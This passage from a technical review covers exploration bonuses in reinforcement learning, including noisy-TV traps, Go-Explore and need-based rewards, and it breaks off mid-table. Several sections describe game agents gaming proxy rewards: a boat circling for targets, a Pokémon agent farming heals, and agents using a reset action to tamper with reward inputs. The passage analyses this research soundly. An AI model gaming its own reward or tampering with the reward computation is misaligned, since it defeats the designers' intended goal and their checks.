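Each event has a "need", a number h between 0 and 1 that starts every episode at 0.5. The event lowers its need, and some needs grow back over time. The reward for a step is the fall in a weighted sum of squared needs:

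V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

reward = V before the step − V after the step

The search chose a weight, a reduction size and a growth rate for each of the four events, twelve numbers in all. In the reward it selected, the first pickup in an episode reduces the need for pickups from 0.5 to zero and gives a reward of 0.632 × 0.25, or about 0.16. The first drop gives 0.24 and the first toggle gives 0.10. These three needs never grow back, so later pickups, drops and toggles give no reward. Only the need for new views grows back, over about 258 steps, and its growth counts as negative reward. The agent therefore cannot get more than 0.64 from the four events in an episode of any length.

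Metoyer tried 120 candidates chosen by CMA-ES, a search method that concentrates on regions where earlier candidates did well, and another 120 drawn at random. He used each candidate to train agents on two tasks, DoorKey and UnlockPickup, which both involve a key and a door. The final test compared the best of each group with three alternatives: the task reward alone, a bonus for episodic novelty, and the hand-designed reward from Metoyer's earlier study. The score is the success rate averaged over all of training, and the number in brackets is how many of the 20 runs solved the task.

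| Reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (not used in the search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by CMA-ES | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) | 0.457 (4) |
| Selected by random search | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) | 0.298 (0) |
| Task reward only | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) | 0.004 (0) |
| Episodic novelty | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) | 0.064 (0) |
| Hand-designed | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) | 0.768 (20) |

The reward selected by CMA-ES carried over to KeyCorridor, where it beat the task reward alone, episodic novelty and the reward from random search. The hand-designed reward did much better still, but its pickup and door events on that task were defined by hand for the key and the door that began locked. On UnlockPickup, where it used generic events, the hand-designed reward did worse than either searched reward.

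Metoyer suggests that the searched reward ran out too early. KeyCorridor has several doors, and opening the first one uses up the bonus for toggles, perhaps long before the agent reaches the locked door. The hand-designed reward kept its incentive until the agent opened the right door. Metoyer did not test this explanation, and the experiment does not separate the effect of hand-wired events from the effect of needs that grow back.

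The last test added an exploit that was absent during the search. On DoorKey, an action that normally does nothing now set all four needs to zero, which gave the agent all the reward available from them at once. This is reward tampering, because the action changes the numbers used to calculate the reward. The average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of solved runs fell from 20 to 4. The success rate was also below the 0.286 achieved with the task reward alone, although that figure comes from runs with different seeds.

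Near the end of training, the agents used the reset on 7.9 per cent of steps, less than the 14.3 per cent expected from random choice among seven actions, and their behaviour was still fairly random. They earned 0.637 per episode from the four events, only slightly more than the 0.592 that agents without the reset earned by doing the task. The collapse probably happened because a reset also removes the bonus's guidance. With three needs at zero for the rest of the episode, the agent gains nothing from the bonus by picking up the key or opening the door.

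Metoyer published the main tests and predictions before running the experiments, which rules out choosing those comparisons afterwards. But the study is a single-author preprint that uses small grids, one learner and one held-out task, and its tamper test covers one reward on one task. No candidate faced a reset during the search, so the search could not reject a reward for being easy to reset. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the environments used for selection.

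### Carrying over the trained policy

Raileanu and Rocktäschel trained agents in mazes with four colours for the walls and goal, then tested them with two other colours, without further learning. The best run for each bonus had an average return of 0.77 with RIDE and with visit counts, 0.76 with RND and 0.73 with ICM, while the agent without a bonus scored zero. But only one of the five ICM runs had learned the task during training. The bonus made a large difference to whether training succeeded but little difference to how well a successful policy coped with new colours.

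A reward can transfer better than a policy when the agent changes. Zheng and colleagues compared their learned reward with RL², a method that trains one policy over many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one. In a small grid with three objects whose values varied between tasks, RL² did better as long as the controls stayed the same. After the researchers swapped left with right and up with down, the transferred policy did poorly, while new agents could still learn from the reward. The reward also worked for agents with four extra diagonal moves and for a different learning algorithm. It depends on changes in the agent's state, regardless of which action caused them. However, every new agent starts with a random policy and has to learn the task again.

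ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games that come without instructions, tests how well a finished system explores and learns in an unfamiliar environment. Readers cannot tell from a score which exploration rewards, if any, the developers used in training. A high score could also come from other parts of the training or from the software around the model, so it is not enough to establish whether any of the bonuses above carry over.

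## How rewards for novelty and surprise miss useful exploration

An intrinsic reward can also fail in the environment where the agent trains. The agent may collect a large bonus by watching random images or repeating a dangerous jump, or it may use up the bonus while half the environment is still unexplored. These failures have different causes, and a method that prevents one often does not prevent the others.

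### Endless randomness

The noisy TV began as a thought experiment. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built one for *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* because their agents had not got stuck on randomness in ordinary games. They used a simulated 3D maze of nine rooms, where the agent starts in the room furthest from the goal and gets a task reward of 1 only for reaching it. The agent can move forwards, look 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also received a prediction-error bonus typically learned to reach it every time, whether the forward model predicted features from an inverse model or from a fixed random network.

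The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. This drastically slowed learning with both types of features, although in long runs some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

A better forward model would not have removed the distraction, because the error is irreducible. Suppose there are 32 equally likely channels and the bonus is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome. Even with a perfect model, the agent would earn a bonus of log 32, about 3.5, each time it changed the channel. Inverse-model features don't filter out this noise, just as they don't filter out the result of a coin that the agent flips itself.

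Sometimes the randomness occurs close to the goal. OpenAI reports that a curious agent with no task reward played the Atari game *Bowling* better than agents trained on a clipped version of the score, probably because the scoreboard flashes unpredictably after a strike. In *Pong*, however, the curious agent tried to prolong the game instead of winning it.

### Taking the noise out of the bonus

One repair is to estimate the noise and subtract it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) calls its version AMA. A network predicts both the next observation and how variable that observation will be:

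bonus = squared prediction error − λ × predicted variance

For a fair coin, both the error and the variance settle at 0.25, so the average bonus is zero at λ = 1. The researchers tested this in a MiniGrid environment where one action replaced about half of the next observation with random values. The noise greatly reduced the number of states visited by an agent with an ordinary prediction-error bonus but hardly affected the AMA agent. However, they chose settings that performed well both with and without the noise, and a designer may not know in advance what noise to expect.

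AMA also has to learn which outcomes are noisy, and until it does, noisy outcomes can still earn a bonus. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* measured this delay with images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 by an image of a random digit from 2 to 9. AMA's bonus took about 400 steps to reach zero in both cases, and until then it was larger for the random images. The bonus from learning-progress monitoring (LPM), which compares a model's error with the error expected before its last update, took about 150 steps and was not larger for the random images. EDT, which rewards distance from states already seen in the episode, kept giving the random images a larger bonus.

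A larger comparison used a simulated car on a hill. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited during training. In the noisy version, the agent could freeze the car and receive random numbers as its observation. The table gives average coverage over five seeds, with standard deviations.

| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
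|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% ± 9.1 | 67.0% ± 14.6 | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% ± 2.0 | 61.0% ± 5.0 | 33.1% |
| EDT | 82.2% ± 13.6 | 53.5% ± 10.5 | 34.9% |
| EME (scaled distance between successive states) | 89.2% ± 3.4 | 32.5% ± 11.3 | 63.6% |
| RND | 45.5% ± 14.5 | 28.0% ± 10.1 | 38.5% |
| AMA | 33.0% ± 12.3 | 13.2% ± 4.6 | 60.0% |
| Error in inverse-model features | 90.9% ± 5.1 | 12.8% ± 3.2 | 85.9% |

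LPM's performance dropped the least when noise was added, but it ranked only fifth of the seven without noise. Its lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is smaller than its own standard deviation, so it may be chance. Attraction to noise explains only part of the drops, because the car cannot move while frozen and even an agent that chose this option at random would lose time. The inverse-model features did worst, as expected when the agent itself switches on the noise.

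*Beyond Noisy-TVs* also tested exploration without a task reward in a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 places to visit. One version had no added noise, one had a wall showing random pixels, and one replaced the agent's view with a random photograph when it chose to stay idle. Over ten seeds, LPM covered 1,434 places with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, the best results in both versions. Its average over all three versions was 1,347.6, which implies about 1,269 without noise, slightly below EDT's 1,276, although the paper claims that LPM had the highest coverage in every version. LPM covered more places with noise than without, which suggests that the differences between versions partly reflect chance or other effects of the changes.

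Another test used the same photographs on three Atari games, each with and without noise. LPM had the best score in four of the six comparisons. With noise, its score fell by 3.9 per cent in *Space Invaders* and 4.7 per cent in *Up'n Down*, and rose by 0.3 per cent in *Ms. Pac-Man*. EME had the best score in *Space Invaders* without noise but lost its entire score with noise. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the LPM agent began to score well within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least 40 million.

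These results make LPM a promising defence against noise. They do not show that it is the best bonus when there is little noise.

### Rarity mistaken for value

An agent can also waste time on events that are rare but not random. Burda and colleagues noticed that their RND agents often kept interacting with things that could kill them after they were already collecting all the task rewards they could reliably get. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent would jump back and forth over a moving skull, move in between laser gates, and step on and off disappearing bridges. Agents behaved similarly in *Pitfall!*, another Atari game.

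The researchers tentatively suggest that dangerous situations are hard to reach, so the agent rarely experiences them and the predictor's error stays high. A plot of the bonus over one episode is consistent with this. They matched eight of its spikes to narrow escapes from enemies and four to lost lives, compared with three to difficult obstacles and two to objects the agent picked up.

The way the learner added up the bonuses may have contributed. It kept counting bonuses past a game over, so dying delayed the agent but did not cut off its future bonuses. In tests without a task reward, agents found more rooms with this setting than when the sum ended at a game over. The researchers argue that ending the sum there can make an agent too cautious, but continuing it also weakens the agent's incentive to avoid danger.

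NovelD gives a bonus only on the first visit to a state in an episode, which would remove some of the incentive to linger. This would work only if the learner treated repeated jumps over the skull as the same state, but a learner that counts whole screens might treat every position of the skull as new. Corrections that preserve the best policy for the task, covered in a later section, do not identify which rare events are worth investigating.

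Exploration bonuses can also be too small to make an agent give up immediate rewards for a long-term plan. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. The last room is behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors closed, which means giving up the immediate task reward for opening them. Burda and colleagues found that the agent's bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for this loss, and the agent got through the last two doors only rarely and by luck.

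Intrinsic rewards can also be sparse. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) points out that an agent can learn from a bonus only after finding it, and gives the example of a button whose effect appears too far away. The agent has no more reason to press that button than to take the first step towards a distant task reward.

### Detachment and derailment

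Most novelty bonuses shrink as the agent collects them, which can leave a region half explored. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2019) calls this problem detachment and illustrates it with two mazes. An agent starts each episode between them and first explores about half of the west maze. It then tries the east maze by chance, finds plenty of bonus there and explores all of it. By then, training on the east maze has probably made its neural network forget the route through the west one. The unexplored half of the west maze would still earn a large bonus, but the agent has already used up the bonus along the way there, so little guides it back.

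Restoring the bonus gradually would let the agent return, but it could then repeat the cycle. Training on stored experience might preserve knowledge of the route, but the store would have to be very large to keep data about the west maze until the agent needed it.

Derailment can happen even if the agent remembers the route. Agents with a bonus usually add randomness to their actions to discover places that earn the bonus, but this randomness can also prevent them from returning to those places. Suppose reaching a distant room takes 100 exact actions and the agent has a 5 per cent chance of making a fatal random choice at each step. It reaches the room with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Reducing randomness so that the chance of a fatal choice is 1 per cent per step raises the success rate to about 37 per cent, but leaves less variety in the agent's actions for finding new rooms.

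Go-Explore separates the two activities. It returns to a stored situation without adding any randomness and only then starts to explore. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, chose among stored situations with probabilities proportional to:

1/√(number of exploration steps that visited it + 1)

This resembles the usual count bonus, but the count determines where the next attempt begins instead of adding to a reward the agent must learn to pursue. In the Atari experiments, the agent then took up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95 per cent of the time to keep moving in a consistent direction.

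A robot-arm experiment gives the most direct comparison between Go-Explore and a novelty bonus. In simulation, an arm with nine joints had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and received a reward only for success. PPO without a bonus found no reward in a billion frames. PPO with a count-based bonus, which grouped situations in the same way as Go-Explore, also found none. It reached only a fraction of the groups that Go-Explore found, despite using 50 times as many frames. The bonus rewarded the arm for touching the object, but the arm never learned to grasp it reliably. After further training on the routes that Go-Explore had found, the arm completed the task in 99 per cent of trials.

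Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the bonus's failure to derailment. The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't isolate derailment as the cause, because Go-Explore restored the simulator to an earlier state and so didn't have to learn how to return. The researchers also built a version that uses a trained policy to return. With the same kinds of domain knowledge, it scored 97,728 on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 20,093 on *Pitfall!*, compared with 1,731,645 and 102,571 for the version that restored states. Both of the policy's scores were above the human average and still rising when training ended. An agent can therefore learn to return without restoring states, though it scored much lower in these tests.

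Neither version solves the problem of deciding what to store. The grouping for the robot arm came from the simulator's internal data. With a crude grouping of images, every random television picture could count as a new place to return to.

### Irrelevant features and curiosity traps

A bonus computed from images can respond to details that don't matter. In the MIT thesis *Understanding Bonus-Based Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen (2021) tested bonuses based on prediction error, state visits and model uncertainty, using video games and environments that isolated the effect of particular features. Chen found that irrelevant features such as colour could bias exploration. For example, an agent might treat a repainted corridor as new and ignore an unexplored corridor that looks like the one it has just left.

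Colour may also partly explain why features learned with an inverse model carried over better than random features to new levels of *Super Mario Bros.* When Burda and colleagues moved agents to a level with the same daytime colours, the earlier training helped with both kinds of features. On a level with night-time colours, it helped only with the inverse-model features. The night level was also harder, so colour may not explain the whole difference.

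Learned features can filter out some irrelevant details, but they can also lose important ones. Burda and colleagues warn that inverse-model features may leave out things the agent cannot immediately affect, such as a sign showing which door is safe, which doesn't help identify the agent's last action. A network trained to reconstruct the whole image would be more likely to keep the sign, but it may also keep noise. Predicting raw pixels keeps everything, and it did badly in all the environments where the researchers compared the options.

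The thesis also found that partial observability, where the agent sees only part of the state, can create "curiosity traps". Suppose a guard walks a fixed route behind a closed door. An agent that cannot see or remember the route will often predict the guard's position wrongly, even though it is not random, and can keep earning a bonus by opening and closing the door. Memory would help if the agent had already seen enough of the route to predict the rest, much as it helped the curiosity agent in the 3D-building benchmark. If nothing the agent can observe reveals the guard's position, the agent cannot distinguish the trap from noise.

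Chen found that prediction-based bonuses did best on tasks where the agent could control how the environment changed, but did not find one kind of bonus that was best throughout. On such tasks, an agent that receives prediction-based bonuses can also get stuck changing channels on a television with a remote control.

### The alarm environment

All these failures involve agents that learn imperfectly, which leaves open whether better learning would prevent them. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, October 2026 preprint) considers agents that have already found a policy with the highest possible intrinsic return.

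They imagine a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. The agent's first action permanently selects one of two modes:

- **Inspect** reveals at once whether the alarm will ever ring. The machine's display then stays blank.
- **Play** reveals nothing about the future of the alarm but keeps the display active. After the start, it shows a digit that depends on which button the agent presses and a colour chosen by a fair coin.

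In both modes, the agent finds out on every other step whether the alarm is ringing. It knows from the beginning how the display works, so it can learn only about the alarm.

Inspecting is strictly more informative than playing, in the sense that someone with the record of an agent that inspected could produce a record of an agent that played. They would copy the alarm observations, simulate the button presses and flip coins for the colours. The simulated record would have exactly the right probabilities, no matter when the alarm rings or whether it rings at all.

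The reverse is impossible. After a million silent steps, the record of an agent that played is equally consistent with an alarm that never rings and one that rings later. Any method of guessing the inspection result from that record must give each answer with the same probability in both cases, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them. If the agent inspects with probability s, the smallest possible error in the worst case is:

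error = (1 − s)/2

The error is 0 for an agent that always inspects and 1/2 for one that always plays. Waiting longer doesn't reduce it, because there is always a possible alarm that has not rung yet.

### Why playing earns more

A count-based bonus rewards playing more than inspecting because the display produces variety. Viteri and colleagues use a bonus of 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the agent has already seen the current observation. There are four possible observations, but after inspecting, the agent sees almost nothing but the blank one. It then earns a total bonus of about 60 over 1,000 steps, compared with about 100 for repeatedly pressing the button for the less common digit. Viteri and colleagues prove that over any fixed period of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the total bonus skips inspection.

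Rewards for surprise have the same effect. Suppose the alarm has an even chance of ever ringing. The first observation then carries an average of two bits of surprise whether the agent inspects or plays. After that, the coin flip that sets the colour adds one more bit each time the active display changes, while the blank display adds none. Playing therefore gives the most reward at every discount between 0 and 1, even though the agent knows from the start that the colours are random.

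Empowerment, a reward for how much the agent's actions can influence what it observes later, favours playing for a different reason. The agent can control the digit on the active display but not the blank display or the alarm, so it would lose influence by inspecting.

Rewarding even coverage can fail too. In a separate environment with three states, the policy with the highest state entropy moves to a random state and stays there. Averaged over many runs, it visits the states evenly, but it never takes the action that would reveal the unknown fact.

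### When information gain works

Information gain and Brier gain both favour inspection, for any finite number of steps and any discount between 0 and 1. Information gain measures the change in the agent's beliefs using the KL divergence. Brier gain is the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities the agent assigns to the possible worlds.

The preference disappears if the agent sums the gains over an infinite run without discounting. Every possible alarm eventually rings, and a long silence makes a future alarm very unlikely, so the average uncertainty of an agent that plays also falls to zero. With the probabilities in the paper, every policy yields a total information gain of two bits. Inspecting is still better in the worst case, but the undiscounted total does not reflect this.

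Other ways of measuring a change in belief can fail because they reward the number of steps it takes to learn something. Suppose one action reveals four random bits at once, while another reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. The total rewards, without discounting, are:

| Measure of belief change | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 bits | 3 bits |
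| Brier gain | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger (squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities) | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute change in the probabilities | 1.88 | 3.00 |

The Hellinger and absolute measures favour the action that reveals less, although both favour inspection in the alarm environment.

Viteri and colleagues prove that a strictly more informative policy always has higher total undiscounted information gain and Brier gain, provided there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent's initial beliefs give each a positive probability. Under the same assumptions, if some policy is at least as informative as every other, the policies with the highest total are exactly the ones with that property.

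A finite number of worlds guarantees a smallest probability, a. If a method reconstructs one record from another with an average error of ε, its error in any one world is at most ε/a, so a small average error means a small worst-case error. The alarm environment has infinitely many possible delays and no smallest probability. The result also holds for some infinite sets of worlds, under stronger conditions.

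These theorems apply to exactly optimal policies, which an agent may not reach in training. An agent with a count bonus might inspect by chance while learning, so its training data could contain facts that its final policy would never collect. An agent rewarded for information gain might fail to find the best policy. The theorems also assume exact beliefs over a known set of possible worlds, whereas VIME and similar methods only approximate beliefs about a neural network's weights.

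The preprint also constructs a score that rises with every strict improvement in information, even with infinitely many worlds. The score measures how well the agent's record can reproduce the results of other experiments, but no algorithm can calculate it in every case. In a small planning study, a simplified version beat Brier gain in 18 of 22 sets of worlds, lost in two and tied in two. This is weak evidence of a practical advantage, because the researchers designed the comparison after looking at the cases, and an earlier test they had specified in advance produced no wins.

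### Facts that are learnable but useless

An agent that ignores noise can still spend its time learning things that don't help with the task. Imagine a building with a million random digits painted on its walls and one switch that opens the door to the goal. The digits never change, so reading them reduces the agent's uncertainty. The agent gains about 3.3 bits of information from each digit, but one bit from learning which of the switch's two positions opens the door.

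None of the fixes above reliably directs the agent to the switch. An ensemble's predictions can differ for unread digits, and LPM can reward the agent while its model learns those digits. Go-Explore can store each newly read wall as a place to return to. Inverse-model features might leave out the digits but could just as easily leave out a sign that explains the switch.

The comparison used by Viteri and colleagues also treats an agent that has read the walls as better informed, because the digits might matter for some task. Their score lets someone give more weight to particular experiments, such as trying the switch, but choosing those weights requires knowing what the agent should find out.

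## How designer-specified rewards are exploited

Rewards computed from the environment's internal state can exclude a noisy TV, but an agent can often trigger the rewarded events without getting any closer to what the designer wants. For example, a designer who knows that the switch matters can reward the agent for flipping it, but the agent may then flip it back and forth for the rest of the episode.

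### Rewards for going in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. When the agent received a reward for getting closer to the goal but no penalty for moving away, it rode in circles. If the circle is 40 metres across and the goal is far away, each lap takes the agent 40 metres closer to the goal and then 40 metres back. The agent is rewarded for 40 metres of progress even though it ends up where it began. An equal penalty for moving away would cancel that reward.

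A better-known case comes from *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game whose score depends on hitting targets along the course, not progress around it. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers rewarded the agent for its score, assuming this would reflect how well it raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

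In both cases, the agent found a cycle that gave a positive net reward each time it was repeated. DeepMind (2020) notes that the boat's targets changed the optimal policy from finishing the race to going in circles. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) attribute well-known bugs in added rewards to not using potential-based shaping, which removes the net gain from such cycles.

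Farming means repeating a cycle of real events for reward. Reward tampering means changing the reward computation or its inputs. The boat is farming because it actually hits the targets. An agent that overwrote the score in the game's memory would be tampering, and could do so without hitting any targets. A designer can prevent farming by changing which events earn reward, but an agent that can alter the record of those events can get around the new rule too.

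### The coordinate reward in *Pokémon Red*

The *Pokémon Red* agent that earned 0.005 for each new coordinate also earned 2 for each story event, such as winning a gym badge. It received further rewards for healing and leveling up its Pokémon, the creatures it fights with. Its developers removed or reweighted these rewards and recorded how often the agent reached seven milestones, including beating Brock (the first gym leader), reaching Cerulean City, and beating Misty (the gym leader there).

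The table gives success rates and averages for some of these tests. The standard agent starts with a Pokémon named Squirtle.

| Agent | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Beat Misty | Heals | Coordinates visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99% | 85% | 27% | 13 | 4,275 |
| No coordinate reward | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 35 |
| Ten times the coordinate reward | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 3,284 |
| No healing reward | 99% | 91% | 7% | 1 | 5,637 |
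| No level reward | 95% | 79% | 31% | 12 | 4,560 |
| Starts with Charmander | 69% | 53% | 2% | 26 | 2,871 |
| Charmander, no healing reward | 94% | 88% | 0% | 3 | 5,399 |
| Starts with Bulbasaur | 95% | 0% | 0% | 399 | 2,283 |
| Bulbasaur, no healing reward | 97% | 26% | 0% | 9 | 4,787 |
| Human players | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23 | 1,997 |

Without the coordinate reward, the agent barely left its starting area and reached none of the milestones. An event earned 400 times as much reward as a new coordinate, but the agent had to travel to find events, and nothing except the coordinate reward rewarded it for travelling.

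Multiplying the coordinate reward by ten did almost as much damage. The agent beat Brock in only 4 per cent of runs and visited fewer coordinates than the standard agent. Its strongest Pokémon averaged level 9, compared with about 28 for the standard agent. The change turned the coordinate reward from a small part of the total into most of it. The agent earned about 164 per run from coordinates and at most 33 from its 16 completed events, while the standard agent earned about 21 from coordinates and at most 104 from events.

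However, the agent with the larger coordinate reward could have earned more of that reward. It earned 164, while the standard agent's 4,275 coordinates would have earned about 214 at the higher rate. Training its Pokémon and beating Brock would have opened up more of the map, but that takes thousands of steps, and the agent could collect nearby coordinates immediately. The discount on later rewards may partly explain its lower total.

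The agent needs the coordinate reward, but the reward also distorts its behavior. Even at the standard weight, the agent visited more than twice as many coordinates as human players and took an average of 25,299 steps to reach Cerulean City, compared with 11,188 for the humans. The tests covered only weights of 0, 0.005 and 0.05, so a weight between these might work better than the standard one.

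### Healing, levels and events

The agent can collect the coordinate reward only once per place in each episode, but it can lose and regain health indefinitely. Bulbasaur has a move that drains health from its opponent, and so do the wild Zubats in a cave on the way to Cerulean City. The agent learned to fight Zubats in almost endless battles, with each side draining the other, and collected a reward each time Bulbasaur recovered. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent took it to a Pokémon Center, which restores health, and collected another reward. It averaged 399 heals per run and never reached Cerulean City. Without the healing reward, it got there in 26 per cent of runs.

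Some agents that started with Charmander fought near their home town and returned to the player's mother for healing. Removing the healing reward raised the share of Charmander runs that reached Cerulean City from 53 to 88 per cent.

But the healing reward also led agents to visit Pokémon Centers, which was useful because a player whose Pokémon have all fainted returns to the last place of healing. Without the reward, agents almost never visited a Pokémon Center, so each defeat sent them back to the start. Their average success rate against Misty was 7 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the standard agent. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points for the standard agent, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

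The agent made similar progress without the level reward, averaging 4.6 milestones compared with 4.2 with it. It still reached similar levels by fighting other trainers, but it ran from most wild Pokémon and ended up with fewer of its own, which became an obstacle later in the game. A designer who looked only at the early milestones might discard a reward that the agent needs later.

The event reward had a different weakness, because it counted optional events, such as receiving a potion, as well as events needed to finish the game, such as winning a badge. Agents often went on to the next city without fighting Misty for her badge, and the developers suggest giving more reward for critical events.

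Discounting can also make an agent choose badly between events. The agent consistently chose Charmander as its first Pokémon, although Squirtle, which was one step further away, is much better against Brock. At the agent's discount factor of 0.997, one step's delay reduces an event reward of 2 by 0.006. Beating Brock takes more than 3,000 steps, and a reward of 2 that far away is worth only about 0.0002. The agent would therefore choose the nearer Pokémon even if the other one guaranteed the badge, unless the choice also affected rewards that came sooner.

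Agents also failed to get past a tree that blocks the way to the third gym. To remove it, the agent must find an item, teach a move to a suitable Pokémon and use that move in front of the tree. The developers write that getting agents to do this would need another reward, but that each refinement risks adding another exploit.

### Penalties for repetition

In early tests, the *PokeRL* agent paced between two tiles to collect small rewards for movement, or pressed the same button over and over. To discourage this, *PokeRL* added penalties for visiting a tile more than three times in an episode, repeating patterns of actions, returning to recent positions, and pressing the same button many times in a row. It also removed two menu buttons.

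The share of episodes with loops fell from 41.2 to 4.7 per cent in samples of 1,000. The developers counted an episode as having a loop if the agent visited one position more than ten times or the pattern detector fired more than twenty times. The penalties directly discourage both, so the drop shows that the agent responded to them but not that it made more progress. After the changes, the agent left the starting house in about 65 per cent of episodes, but the paper does not give the corresponding figure without the penalties.

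Large penalties made training collapse because they outweighed the positive rewards, so the developers made them about ten times smaller.

One of the additions, a small bonus for breaking out of a repetitive pattern, could create a new cycle in which the agent starts patterns in order to break them. *PokeRL* does not report that this happened, and the penalties for repetition may outweigh the bonus.

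### A reward with a fixed maximum

A designer could instead limit the total reward available from a set of events. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether such a limit prevents exploitation. He used the type of need-based reward that he later tuned by automated search.

This version has three needs, for seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors, and each grows by a fixed amount g per step. A new view lowers its need by 0.1, while picking up an object or opening a door lowers the matching need to zero. As in the searched version, the needs start at 0.5 and the reward for a step is the fall in D, the sum of their squares, but here the sum is unweighted.

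Over an episode of T steps, the middle terms cancel:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D₍T−1₎ − D₍T₎) = D₀ − D₍T₎

D starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and cannot fall below zero, so the agent can collect at most 0.75 in total. Metoyer proves that the same limit holds for discounted returns.

He then gave the agent the same kind of reset action as in the test of the searched reward. An agent that uses it on the first step gets the full 0.75 at once, and each later reset gives only as much as the needs have regained since the previous one.

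In DoorKey, reaching the goal adds a task reward of up to 1, and finishing sooner earns more. An agent that never reaches the goal can get at most 0.75 in total, whether it farms, tampers or does both. Metoyer calculated what an agent could earn by solving the task in 200 sampled layouts. At the two growth rates he used for the reset tests, the shortest route without resets always earned at least 1.187 after discounting. With one or two well-timed resets, the agent could always earn at least 1.462. The best policy in each of these layouts therefore solves the task.

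### What happened with the reset

The trained agents almost never solved the task. Metoyer trained them using PPO with 20 random seeds in each of four settings, with and without the reset. The settings differed in how fast the needs grew and in whether the learner rescaled its advantages (estimates of how much better each action turned out than expected). He counted a seed as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes near the end of training.

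| Growth per step | Advantages rescaled | Solved with reset | Solved without reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | yes | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/160 | no | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/40 | yes | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| 1/40 | no | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| All settings | | 2 of 80 | 71 of 80 |

The result was similar in KeyCorridor, where no seed solved the task with the reset and all 20 did without it.

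The agents didn't simply learn to press the reset over and over. An agent choosing at random would press it on 14.3 per cent of steps. At the slower growth rate, the median agent pressed it on 6.1 per cent of steps with rescaling and 9.6 per cent without. At the faster rate, it did so on 27.0 per cent with rescaling and 18.9 per cent without. The agents also chose among the other actions almost at random. They picked up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent, and most episodes ran nearly to the 640-step limit.

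This kept their needs low but left most of the available reward uncollected. In later tests on the 200 layouts, the typical agent in each setting earned a discounted return of 0.69 to 0.72, less than half that of the best solutions.

### Bad optimum or failed learning

The boat and DoorKey agents both exploited a proxy reward, but for different reasons. The boat earned more by circling than it could by racing normally, so a better learner would have become better at circling. In DoorKey, solving the task earned more than any amount of tampering, so a better learner would have solved it. Changing the learner might be enough to fix a failure to learn like DoorKey's, but removing a bad optimum like the boat's requires changing the rewards, the environment or the available actions.

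Metoyer's calculation assumes the agent can see the whole maze, but the trained agents had MiniGrid's usual partial view. Even so, at the slower growth rate with rescaling, agents with the same partial view solved DoorKey in all 20 seeds without the reset. By the end of training, the median agent under these settings had almost stopped using the action that would have been the reset, so the same policy would have solved the task with the reset available.

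It is not clear why the learner failed. One likely cause is that resetting the agent's needs removes the reward for useful steps, as it did when Metoyer added a reset to the reward he found by search. Without a reset, at a growth rate of 1/160, the need to pick something up reaches about 0.61 after 17 steps, so picking up the key then lowers D by about 0.37. If the agent resets its needs at the start, the need reaches only 0.11 in the same time, and picking up the key lowers D by about 0.01.

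But this can't be the whole explanation. If the reset had only removed the guidance, the agents should have done about as well as agents with the task reward alone. Agents with the task reward alone solved 11 of 20 seeds in DoorKey with rescaling, and all 20 in KeyCorridor. Agents with the reset and slow growth solved 1 of 20 in DoorKey with rescaling. The additional reward had helped a great deal before Metoyer added the reset, but once the reset was in place, the agents did worse than with no additional reward.

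Most agents with the reset never learned to reach the goal reliably, although they reached it by chance early in training. Only 7 of 77 seeds showed partly learned success followed by a decline, so the logs did not support Metoyer's original view that the agents were learning the task and then abandoning it for the reset.

### Charging for the reset

Metoyer tried a small penalty for each use of the reset in one setting, with growth of 1/160 and rescaled advantages, and it restored learning there.

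| Cost per reset | Seeds solved | Average success over training | Steps on which the median agent used the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 4% | 6.1% |
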